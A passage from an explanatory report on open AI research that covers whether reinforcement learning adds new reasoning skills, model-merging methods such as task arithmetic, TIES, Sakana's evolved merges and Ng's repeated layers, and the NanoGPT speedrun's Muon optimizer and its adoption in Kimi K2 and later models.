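| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's single-attempt score nearly tripled, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than before. In another comparison, on AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had solved. The results were similar for six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO.

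With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, but when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, they found that the base model had usually produced at least one valid solution. Guessing is also much less likely to work in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests. Memorization is harder to rule out, since Qwen may have recalled some of the AIME 2024 solutions. But the team also saw the pattern in Llama, which shows much less sign of having memorized the benchmarks.

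Through distillation, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student did learn to solve problems that its base model couldn't, since it solved more problems at every number of attempts. The reproducibility study's figures for AIME 2024 show the same contrast. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, while the lead of s1.1, which was trained on R1's reasoning, grew from 5.7 points to 13.5.

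In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed that reinforcement learning may need to change only a few tokens to redirect a whole solution. They let a Qwen3 base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% on its own. With 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, because changing only those tokens avoided some of the narrowing that reinforcement learning causes.

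### Evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new skills

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer. ProRL argued that the trained model could solve some problems that its base model couldn't, even with many attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that this happened on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, while progress on others levelled off. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

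Short runs might not add much because GRPO learns nothing when every answer in a group is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no reward to learn from. It reports that a curriculum, which typically moves from easier to harder problems, can get past this limit.

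It is hard to know whether a skill is new to an ordinary language model, because nobody can search all of its pretraining data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language of symbols. The language's rules let the model replace one string with another. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol, and it was rewarded only for reaching the right one.

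The harder problems needed more single steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only by finding shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no shortcuts. The base model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could reliably solve such problems within 16. The researchers could check every step against the rules, and most of the shortcuts were valid and kept reappearing in later solutions.

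A simpler method, fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers, improved faster at first but then stalled. It copied everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures, so it discouraged steps that appeared more often in failed attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a full language model, in simplifying logic circuits.

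This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure from steps the model already knew, though it seems much less able to supply the steps themselves. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers removed a third of the basic skills, and every problem that used them, from a model's reinforcement learning. Training on the remaining problems did not recover the missing skills. Putting those skills back as isolated exercises didn't help much with longer problems either, because the model also needed practice at combining them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise concludes that some of the gains from reinforcement learning come from new combinations of skills, not just from making existing solutions more likely.

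*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. It finds that training on hard problems can teach a model to solve new ones but also makes it forget how to solve some easier ones. In subjects the model has trained on heavily, the losses can hide the gains, so pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. In less familiar subjects, the model forgets less, so the gains are visible. If this is right, an overall pass@k curve can miss new skills, and researchers should look at which problems a model becomes able to solve and which it no longer can.

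Reinforcement learning can add reasoning ability, but most open projects could afford only short runs on small models, and these seem mainly to have made existing ability more reliable. The evidence for new skills is strongest in artificial tasks and weakest in competition mathematics, the subject of most R1 reproductions.

### Which reproduction results hold up

The distillation results are the most reliable. Models such as OpenThinker and Open R1 kept most of their gains under independent testing, including on newer questions, and distillation gave small models abilities that their base models lacked. But R1 already had those abilities, so distillation is both the most dependable way to add ability to a small model and the clearest case of diffusion.

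Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, the gains of DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero hold up, although DeepScaleR's is smaller than first reported. DAPO's gain also holds up when the model gets a single attempt at each problem. Yue and colleagues found that its 32-billion-parameter model scored nearly 30 points above its base model on AIME 2024 under that condition, but the base model overtook it when both had enough attempts. Oat-Zero's record does not hold up, but the length bias its makers found in GRPO is still real because it follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the model's score.

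Claims about new kinds of reward are least trustworthy when they rest only on results from Qwen models on MATH-500. Anyone repeating that work should first compare the new reward with a random one, and should use another model family and newer questions.

Greater reliability can matter a great deal in practice. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. A user would reasonably say the model had gained the ability to do the task, even though it could already do every step. Pass@k on short mathematics problems is a poor measure of this kind of progress.

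It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning at the large laboratories creates new reasoning ability. DeepSeek reported a similar pattern in its 2024 paper introducing GRPO. R1-Zero's improvement on AIME could also be largely a gain in reliability, since it started from DeepSeek-V3's base model, which was much stronger than any model the small projects used. Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion to the compute that open projects use, and a company that trains for far longer may well get more new skills from the same method. Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's or Anthropic's trained models with their base models, because neither company releases the base models.

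## Merging models and repeating their layers

The R1 reproductions all involved further training. Model merging instead builds a new model by doing arithmetic on the parameters of existing ones, so it takes very little compute. If merging could combine the skills of thousands of separately trained models, volunteers could get around their shortage of compute.

### Why models from one base can combine

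Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, does not change the network's output, so two networks trained from scratch may do the same job with their units in different places. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that averaging the parameters of two such networks mixes unrelated parts and usually destroys what both had learned.

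Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem. They start with the same units in the same places, and those units tend to keep their roles. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters only slightly, so the models usually stay in one region of low loss. Parameters partway between those of two such models tend to lie in that region too, and so to give a working model.

The simplest way to use this is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced. Subtracting the base model's parameters from a fine-tuned model's gives a task vector, the list of changes that fine-tuning made. The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these vectors:

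θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the base model, θᵢ is the i-th fine-tuned model, and λᵢ sets how strongly its changes count.

If a base model had only two parameters, (1, 1), fine-tuning on mathematics might turn it into (3, 1), and fine-tuning on Japanese might turn it into (1, 4). Subtracting the base model from each gives the task vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 3). Adding both task vectors to the base model, each with a weight of 1, gives a merged model of (3, 4), which keeps both sets of changes.

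If the Japanese model were (−1, 4) instead, its task vector would be (−2, 3), the two task vectors would add up to (0, 3), and the merged model would be (1, 4), without the change that helped with mathematics. Plain averaging, which sets both weights to a half, does some damage even in the first case, because it halves every change and gives (2, 2.5).

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image-recognition tasks were nearly at right angles, like the first pair in the example. Merging two specialist models kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and merging eight kept 91.2%. But large networks are more complicated than the example, because changing one parameter can affect many skills. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) concludes that merging works when each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task.

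Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce interference directly with *TIES-Merging*. TIES first discards the smallest changes in each task vector, typically keeping the largest 20%. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three models change a parameter by +3, −1 and +0.1, a plain average gives +0.7. TIES would probably discard the +0.1 as too small, then exclude the −1 because the remaining total is positive, giving +3.

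On T5-large, a language model from Google, TIES averaged 76.9% across the tasks and task arithmetic averaged 73.3%. The separate specialist models averaged 88.8%, so TIES offered the convenience of a single model but scored 11.9 points lower.

### Evolving a Japanese mathematics model

Choosing which language models to merge, and in what proportions, depended heavily on guesswork. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes how Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, automated these choices. The team started with a Japanese language model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base, Mistral 7B, and tried to merge them into one that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese.

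One search used an evolutionary algorithm to look for the best mixing weights. The algorithm proposed settings for how much of each task vector to keep and how heavily to weight it, tested the merged models on 1,069 translated problems, and then proposed new settings close to the most successful ones. After 1,000 trials, the team kept the best model.

The other search left the parameters alone and changed the path through the layers. A language model normally runs each of its layers once, in order. Sakana's program lined up the 64 layers of two models, placed three copies of that sequence end to end, and chose which of the resulting 192 layers to use and which to skip. It also learned how much to scale the signal between layers that weren't adjacent in the original models. Removing this scaling cut the evolved model's performance by more than 20%.

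Sakana tested the results on 250 other problems and counted an answer only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Mathematics parent (WizardMath) | 18.4% |
| Mathematics parent (Abel) | 30.0% |
| Merge by path through layers | 36.4% |
| Merge by mixing weights | 52.0% |
| Merge by both | 55.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4% |
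| GPT-4 | 78.8% |

The mathematics models lost points for their poor Japanese, so much of the gain came from combining existing skills. The merged model was still much more useful than any of its three parents, and it solved some problems that none of them had solved.

The search made a large difference. TIES with ordinary settings scored 4.4%, and a standard way of stacking layers from two models scored zero. The best score from fine-tuning a single parent on the same 1,069 problems was 43.2%. But the search required generating over a million answers, from 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems.

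The automated search is an advance in method. The model it produced spread existing capabilities and did not advance the frontier, because GPT-4 could already solve many more of the problems in Japanese.

### Merging models at random

Sakana picked parent models with complementary skills and tuned the merge for one task. Volunteers' work will accumulate only if merging also works on models that overlap or conflict with one another, as most public models do. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) studied this case in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random selections of two to twelve versions with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks.

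Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, gave reliable gains. Every task arithmetic merge of six or more models beat its base model, but the average improvement was only about one percentage point even with all twelve. TIES gained about a tenth of a point. Two newer methods made the merged model worse as more models were added, and one of them lost more than five points with twelve. Another technique, combined with task arithmetic, matched the gain from task arithmetic alone with twelve models but lost 4.5 points on average with two.

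The slight gain from task arithmetic is more impressive than it looks, because three quarters of the fine-tuned models being merged scored below their own base.

Hitit and colleagues also report that merges usually beat the best fine-tuned version in three of the four families. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even the best fine-tuned version was worse than the base model in both Qwen families and only a tenth of a point better in the smaller Llama family. Only the larger Llama model had a clearly improved version, which scored 59.0% against 56.9% for the base. No merge of four or more models beat that version, so someone who wanted the strongest Llama model would have done better to use it alone.

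Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, found a similar compromise with better-matched parents. They merged Alibaba's general-purpose, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its versions for mathematics and programming. The merged models mostly scored between their two parents. SLERP, which moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, did best. TIES and a more elaborate variant did worst, and their merges often scored below both parents.

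Merging also runs into diminishing returns. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how well 10,866 merged models predicted text, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the loss after merging k specialists into a base model of size N followed the formula

L = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

where L∞ is a floor that merging can't get below, A sets how much merging can help, and b is a small correction. If b is close to zero, going from one specialist to five removes 80% of the avoidable loss, and going from five to ten removes only another 10%. The floor falls as the base model gets larger.

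The study merged at most nine specialists, so applying the formula to thousands is an extrapolation. If it holds, most of the volunteers' models would add almost nothing, and the size of the base model would limit how good the merged model could get. For open models to win by combining separately trained experts, as Lambert suggests they could, people would then need a very large base model and a better way to combine the experts.

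### Ng's repeated layers

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) explains how David Noel Ng, a hobbyist, raised a model's score by running some of its layers twice. In mid-2024, Ng's model took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models by their average score on six benchmarks.

The idea came partly from Goliath-120b, a model that a Hugging Face user called Alpindale made in November 2023 by alternating blocks of layers from two fine-tuned Llama 2 models. In several places, Goliath sent the output of a later layer back into an earlier one, which had not happened in either model's training. Ng did not find Goliath especially good but was astonished that it worked at all. Perhaps the early layers translated text into an internal form, the late layers translated it back, and the middle layers could usefully process it for longer.

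To test this, Ng tried repeating every possible block of consecutive layers in Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. This produced 3,240 variations to compare with the original. Two gaming graphics cards could run a compressed version of the model but could not train it, and they would have taken years to run the full benchmarks on every variation. Ng therefore used two quick tests. In one, the model solved 16 very hard arithmetic problems, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number, giving only the answers and getting partial credit for near misses. In the other, it rated the strength of people's emotions in social situations.

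The best variation ran layers 45 to 51 twice, which increased the model from 72 to 78 billion parameters without changing the values of the original ones. Ng applied it to a version of Qwen2-72B that another user, MaziyarPanahi, had fine-tuned, and submitted the result to the leaderboard.

The average score rose by about 1.1 points (2.6%), from about 43.6 for the starting model to 44.75. The largest gains were 3.6 points on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long texts, and 2.9 on hard mathematics problems. The score for following instructions fell by 1.7. Nearly all of the winning score therefore came from Alibaba's training and MaziyarPanahi's fine-tuning.

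Ng chose the layers without using the leaderboard's benchmarks, so the gain can't come from picking whichever variation happened to do best on them. As another control, Ng repeated single layers, which almost always lowered the scores. Ng inferred that groups of layers work as units and help only when the model repeats the whole group. Repeating many other blocks of layers made the model worse, and some made it produce endless nonsense.

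### Later tests and a sceptical explanation

In March 2026, Ng repeated the experiment on a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. The follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, describes a much wider search that included combinations of several blocks and used a program to rank two million variations by predicted score. Ng then retested 397 variations on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social situations. Simple blocks from the middle of the model gave the best results for their size. The table shows their gains on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

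| Layers repeated | Arithmetic | Emotions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 33 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

These results support the claim that repeating layers can raise scores on newer models. They count against the idea that only repeating whole groups of layers helps, because repeating layer 33 alone gave over 90% of the largest gain on the emotions test. They also conflict with Ng's earlier search on the same model. In that search, which used only 16 social situations, repeating any single layer raised the emotions score by no more than 0.013. Either the small test was very unreliable or the two setups differed.

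The follow-up reports results only for arithmetic and the social situations, which come from the public benchmark EQ-Bench. Both tests require short answers without visible reasoning, so the gains may not carry over to the longer tasks that people use these models for. Ng also chose the four best variations using the same scores shown in the table, which tends to exaggerate their gains.

The follow-up offers some evidence about why the model still works when its layers are repeated. Ng compared the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B on English and Chinese sentences. In the middle layers, the state for a sentence was closer to the state for its translation than to the state for a different sentence in the same language. If these layers all work on a similar internal form, a later one can pass its output to an earlier one without much disruption. But the comparison used only four sentences, and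 it doesn't show that the second pass adds reasoning.

A more sceptical explanation is that repeating layers disrupts a behaviour the model picked up in later training, such as refusing or hedging, that was lowering its scores. Many middle layers change their input only slightly, so running them twice might add little in itself. The lower score for following instructions fits this explanation, though it fits others too. It would help to compare the effect on a base model, which has had no such later training, with the effect on its fine-tuned versions, but Ng's posts don't report that comparison.

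Ng was also not the first to reuse layers. In the online discussion *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, a reader pointed to SOLAR 10.7B, a 2023 model whose makers duplicated many of a smaller model's layers, and to a 2025 project that trained a model to run one block repeatedly. Ng replied that SOLAR had needed further pretraining before it improved. Improving a finished model without any training seems to be Ng's own contribution, and it is a small advance in method if independent tests confirm it.

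### Where merging came from and how far it has gone

By 2018, researchers were averaging versions of a model from a single training run. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers at American and Israeli universities, Google and Meta, extended this to models fine-tuned separately with different settings. Task arithmetic came from the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and Ai2, and TIES came from the University of North Carolina, IBM and MIT.

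Hobbyists then did more than anyone to try out and spread merging. Akiba and colleagues say that for a time the most popular versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were hobbyists' merges. Later, the open toolkit mergekit made the main methods easy to use on language models, and merges filled the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The hobbyists' most original work was stacking layers from different models, as Alpindale did. Sakana then turned this stacking into a systematic search.

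Some large developers use merging too. Hitit and colleagues cite work by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, whose merged models kept much of the skill of the specialist models they combined but did not exceed it. They also cite a study that merged Google's private PaLM models at sizes up to 64 billion parameters. Song and Zheng, who work at Tencent, call merging a mainstream part of language-model development. These examples are good evidence that companies take merging seriously, but they don't show how much it contributes to the leading models.

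One merge did set a record on a major benchmark. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged several fine-tuned versions of the image model ViT-G and scored 90.94% on ImageNet. The previous record was 90.88%, a difference of about 30 images in a test of 50,000. The best single version scored 90.78%, which would not have beaten the record. Strictly speaking, the merge was a capability advance, but it was a tiny one and depended on a model that Google had trained.

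None of the language-model merges described here outperformed the best existing system. Sakana's model was well behind GPT-4 on the task Sakana had tuned it for. Ng's model led a ranking that left out closed models. By early 2026, fine-tuned descendants of Ng's model held the top four places, with averages of up to 52.08, but the leaderboard had already shut down, so no newer models were being added. Ng had lost interest before that, as it became clear that some competitors were training on the test questions.

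## Training methods invented in the open and adopted by large developers

Merging only works on models that are already trained. A better training method can have a larger effect, because a company can use it in its next big model. The best recent example is Muon, which came from a public contest to train a very small language model as fast as possible. Muon is an optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's parameters after each batch of text. Nine months after Muon set its first record in the contest, Moonshot announced that it had trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a modified version.

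### The NanoGPT speedrun

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy published a program that trained a copy of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Training took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The researcher Keller Jordan turned this into a race, the NanoGPT speedrun. Under the rules in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, every entrant uses eight H100s and must match Karpathy's copy by reaching a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a public dataset. At a loss of 3.28, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%.

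Whoever reaches the target fastest holds the record and publishes the code, and the next entrant starts from that code. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. The table also includes times from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* and the latest record, which Wang (2026) announced.

| Date | Record time |
|---|---:|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
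| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| June 2026 | 1 minute 17 seconds |

Jordan saw the speedrun as a way to fix a common problem in optimizer research. Researchers often compare their new method with a badly tuned version of AdamW, the standard optimizer, which makes the new method look better than it is. In the speedrun, anyone who can tune AdamW well enough to beat the new method can switch back to it and take the record.

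Entrants also have to account for luck, which few of the R1 reproductions did. In May 2026, three Yale students cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). They tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made things worse. The one that worked let them stop training 30 steps earlier, and they ran it ten times to show that the average loss still met the target. Ten runs with the same early stop but without their idea had an average loss of 3.283, just above the target.

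Most of the speedrun's progress came from existing ideas. METR estimates that techniques imported from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, techniques the entrants adapted made it another 3.0 times faster, and techniques invented in the speedrun made it another 1.6 times faster. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, and *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) credits it with a 1.35-fold speedup. All the other inventions together therefore made training about 1.2 times faster, although METR counts a third of the later records as inventions.

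The gains have carried over to somewhat larger models. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison (2026), training the full-size GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy can now train an equally good model for about $73. Many of the recent improvements came from the speedrun.

AI systems now do some of the search for better training methods. The Yale students got some of their ideas from closed models, and Wang describes the June record as the work of an AI system built to improve AI. In a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time, Prime Intellect's AI agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry, though the company's staff intervened about 100 times.

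### How Muon changes a model's parameters

After each batch, the training program calculates a gradient for every matrix of parameters, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. AdamW rescales each number in the gradient separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole, in three steps:

M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t

O_t = NewtonSchulz(M_t)

W_t = W_{t−1} − ηO_t

The first line adds the new gradient G to the momentum, a fading total of earlier gradients. With μ at its usual value of 0.95, each gradient's influence shrinks by 5% a step. The second line makes the momentum matrix nearly orthogonal. The third subtracts the result, scaled by the learning rate η, from the parameters W.

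Any matrix acts along a set of independent directions, and its singular values measure its strength in each. In language models, a few directions usually dominate the momentum. An orthogonal matrix has a strength of 1 in every direction, so orthogonalizing the momentum keeps its directions but evens out their strengths. According to Jordan, this helps because some weak directions matter for learning, and an ordinary update barely moves the model along them.

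Calculating the singular values exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides the momentum by its overall size to get a matrix X, then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The formula keeps the directions the same and turns each singular value x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. Suppose the momentum has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1. Its overall size is √(10² + 1² + 0.1²), or 10.05, and the values change as follows.

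| Step | Started at 10 | Started at 1 | Started at 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After division | 0.995 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 | 1.090 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.697 |

The smallest value grows about 3.4-fold per step until it catches up with the larger ones, which fluctuate between 0.7 and 1.1. The strongest direction starts out 100 times as strong as the weakest and ends up almost equal to it. The values don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that anything from about 0.7 to 1.3 works just as well.

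Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW still updates the rest. Muon stores one running total per parameter instead of AdamW's two, which reduced memory use on each chip by 9% in a fine-tuning test by PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used training software. But each step takes longer. *Gram Newton-Schulz* estimates that orthogonalizing takes 2% to 17% of training time, depending on the setup, and presents a version that takes about half as long.

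### Moonshot's tests on larger models

Jordan's group tested Muon on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They did not establish whether it would work above 20 billion parameters, or on a large cluster where each matrix is split across many chips.

In February 2025, Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) reported that Muon's advantage shrank at first with larger models and more text. Some parameters kept growing until the chips could no longer represent them precisely. Moonshot fixed this by adding weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

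They also made the size of the changes consistent. In an orthogonal update to a matrix with A rows and B columns, a typical entry has a size of 1/√max(A, B), so parameters in large matrices change too little. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B), which brings a typical entry to 0.2 in every matrix, about the same as with AdamW. The last step became

W_t = W_{t−1} − η(0.2√max(A, B) O_t + λW_{t−1})

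where λ sets the amount of weight decay. Developers could now switch to Muon and keep the learning rate they had already tuned for AdamW.

Moonshot then searched for AdamW's best settings and trained models of five sizes, from 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimizer. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the compute AdamW needed. Moonshot also used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 1.2 trillion tokens, and repeated the run with AdamW. The Muon version scored higher on the programming test HumanEval (37.2% to 29.3%) and on MATH (19.8% to 16.1%). The two versions scored almost the same on general knowledge, and the Muon version scored two points lower on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

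Muon did not help with fine-tuning a model that someone else had pretrained in the usual way. When Moonshot fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B with both optimizers, the Muon version scored lower on all four tests. Most hobbyists fine-tune other people's models, so companies that pretrain their own have gained more from Muon than the community that invented it.

### Kimi K2 and later models

At the next scale, very high attention scores became a new problem. A model computes these scores by comparing a query from one token with keys from others, and it draws more heavily on tokens with higher scores. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test run with 53 billion parameters in which the highest scores soon passed 1,000, a level that can make training unstable. In Moonshot's experiments, this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW.

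Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, tracks the highest score S in each attention head. If S goes above 100, QK-Clip multiplies the matrices that produce the queries and keys by √(100/S). For a score of 400, it halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. With QK-Clip, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. The highest scores stayed at the limit early on and drifted below it after about 30% of the training.

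Other open-weight companies followed. PyTorch reports that Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that DeepSeek chose Muon for most parts of its model because training converged faster and was more stable. Its first eight Newton–Schulz steps use the same three coefficients that Jordan found for the speedrun. *MeqMuon* (2026) notes that DeepSeek also kept Moonshot's scaling rule, with 0.18 in place of 0.2. DeepSeek doesn't need QK-Clip because it controls the attention scores in another way. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using both Muon and QK-Clip.

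Chipmakers and software projects now support Muon too. In NVIDIA's training tests of Kimi K2 on 256 of its chips, the model itself ran only about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW. PyTorch includes Muon as a standard option and uses Jordan's original scaling rule by default.

Much less is known about closed laboratories. OpenAI hired Jordan after Muon's release, which suggests interest, but OpenAI and its rivals may already have had something similar. Anil (2026), who worked on scaling up an older optimizer called Shampoo, describes Muon as the Shampoo family under a new name and says a better optimizer now exists. If closed laboratories already had methods as good as Muon, its publication mainly helped their poorer competitors catch up.

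### How much Muon saves

*Muon* (2025), a separate study of models with a memory-saving form of attention, also found that the Muon optimizer needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer more carefully in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) and found a smaller advantage. According to a set of research notes also titled *Muon*, they measured a speedup of 1.3 to 1.4 times for models with up to 520 million parameters and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They projected that the speedup would disappear at around 7 billion.

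Moonshot's own results show slight signs of the same trend. Moonshot fitted the loss as 2.506C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608C^−0.054 for AdamW, where C is the training compute. AdamW starts with a higher loss but improves slightly faster, so the two curves would eventually meet. The exponents are too close to estimate where.

Still, a projection from 1.2 billion parameters is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Muon probably saves compute at that scale, since DeepSeek and Z.ai train such models with it and would have little reason to do the extra engineering if AdamW worked as well. But nobody has published a full-size comparison that shows how much it saves, and the saving could be well below half.

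*Musec* (2026) found another weakness in Muon. It trained small models of three sizes at a range of learning rates, and at the highest rate Muon failed at every size. Moonshot's version with QK-Clip failed at two sizes and did badly at the third. The paper's proposed replacement stayed stable throughout. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a lower rate, as Moonshot did, so it mainly narrows the range of learning rates at which Muon works.

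It is also unclear why Muon works. In *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025), Muon-like methods reliably beat Adam after careful tuning. But SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, gained more per step than Muon while evening out the singular values less, so evening them out can't be the whole explanation. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) argue that Muon succeeds because it makes good step sizes easy to guarantee, and that the geometric theory behind it is irrelevant to its success.

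### Who deserves the credit

Muon's central idea is older than the speedrun. Google researchers introduced Shampoo in 2018. It multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from earlier gradients. If it uses only the current gradient G, the update is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4)

A direction with a singular value of 10 is multiplied by 10^(−1/2) on each side, which leaves 10 × 10^(−1/2) × 10^(−1/2) = 1. Every other singular value also becomes 1, so the result is exactly what Muon approximates, apart from the momentum. Other academics had orthogonalized gradients directly in 2015 and 2022, but with slower calculations. In the 2022 experiments, a well-tuned older optimizer still did better.

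Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse supplied much of the theory. In a 2024 paper, they pointed out what Shampoo does in this simple case and recommended Newton–Schulz iteration to calculate it. Both are among Muon's seven authors. Jordan's contributions included applying the momentum before orthogonalizing, finding coefficients that work in five steps, and showing that the method worked in a contest others could check. Vlado Boža found that Muon works better when it treats queries, keys and values separately. Yuchen Jin ran the larger tests and paid for most of the computing.

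Anil's description of Muon as a new name for old work is therefore partly fair. But Shampoo had been public for six years without replacing AdamW as the usual choice for language models, and Moonshot adopted Muon within months. Muon was valuable because it was a simple version that needed little compute and came with convincing evidence.

Muon's development also required a company, though perhaps not for everything. Moonshot saw the runaway parameters in a model with 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. By a rough estimate, that run would take about two days on the speedrun's eight processors, and another group added weight decay to Muon at about the same time. The exploding attention scores, however, appeared in a model far too large for volunteers to train. Finding and fixing that problem required a large cluster, but if Moonshot hadn't done it, another company probably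 would have. Essential AI, for example, had also tested Muon with large batches.

Muon improved training methods but did not directly advance frontier capabilities, because Kimi K2, which was trained with it, was behind the best closed models at release. Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Claude 4 Opus scored 72.5%.

The simple model of the lag used earlier can convert Muon's compute savings into time for a developer like Moonshot. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, halving the compute needed equals about three and a half months of progress, while a 1.1-fold saving equals only two weeks. Muon probably advanced the frontier by less than three and a half months even if closed laboratories use it, since they might otherwise have used SOAP or another relative of Shampoo.

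### Longer context, from forum posts to YaRN

Jianlin Su, a co-author of Moonshot's Muon study, also created rotary position encoding (RoPE), a widely used way to represent each token's position in a text. In 2023, hobbyists found how to extend RoPE so that existing models could read much longer documents.

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For the token at position m, it rotates pair i by an angle of mθᵢ, where

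θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d)

and d is the length of the query, typically 128. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and this depends on how far apart they are. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.000115.

Meta's first LLaMA models trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Over that distance, the slowest-rotating pair completes less than a twentieth of a turn. In a longer text, the pair reaches angles that did not occur in training, and the output soon becomes nonsense.

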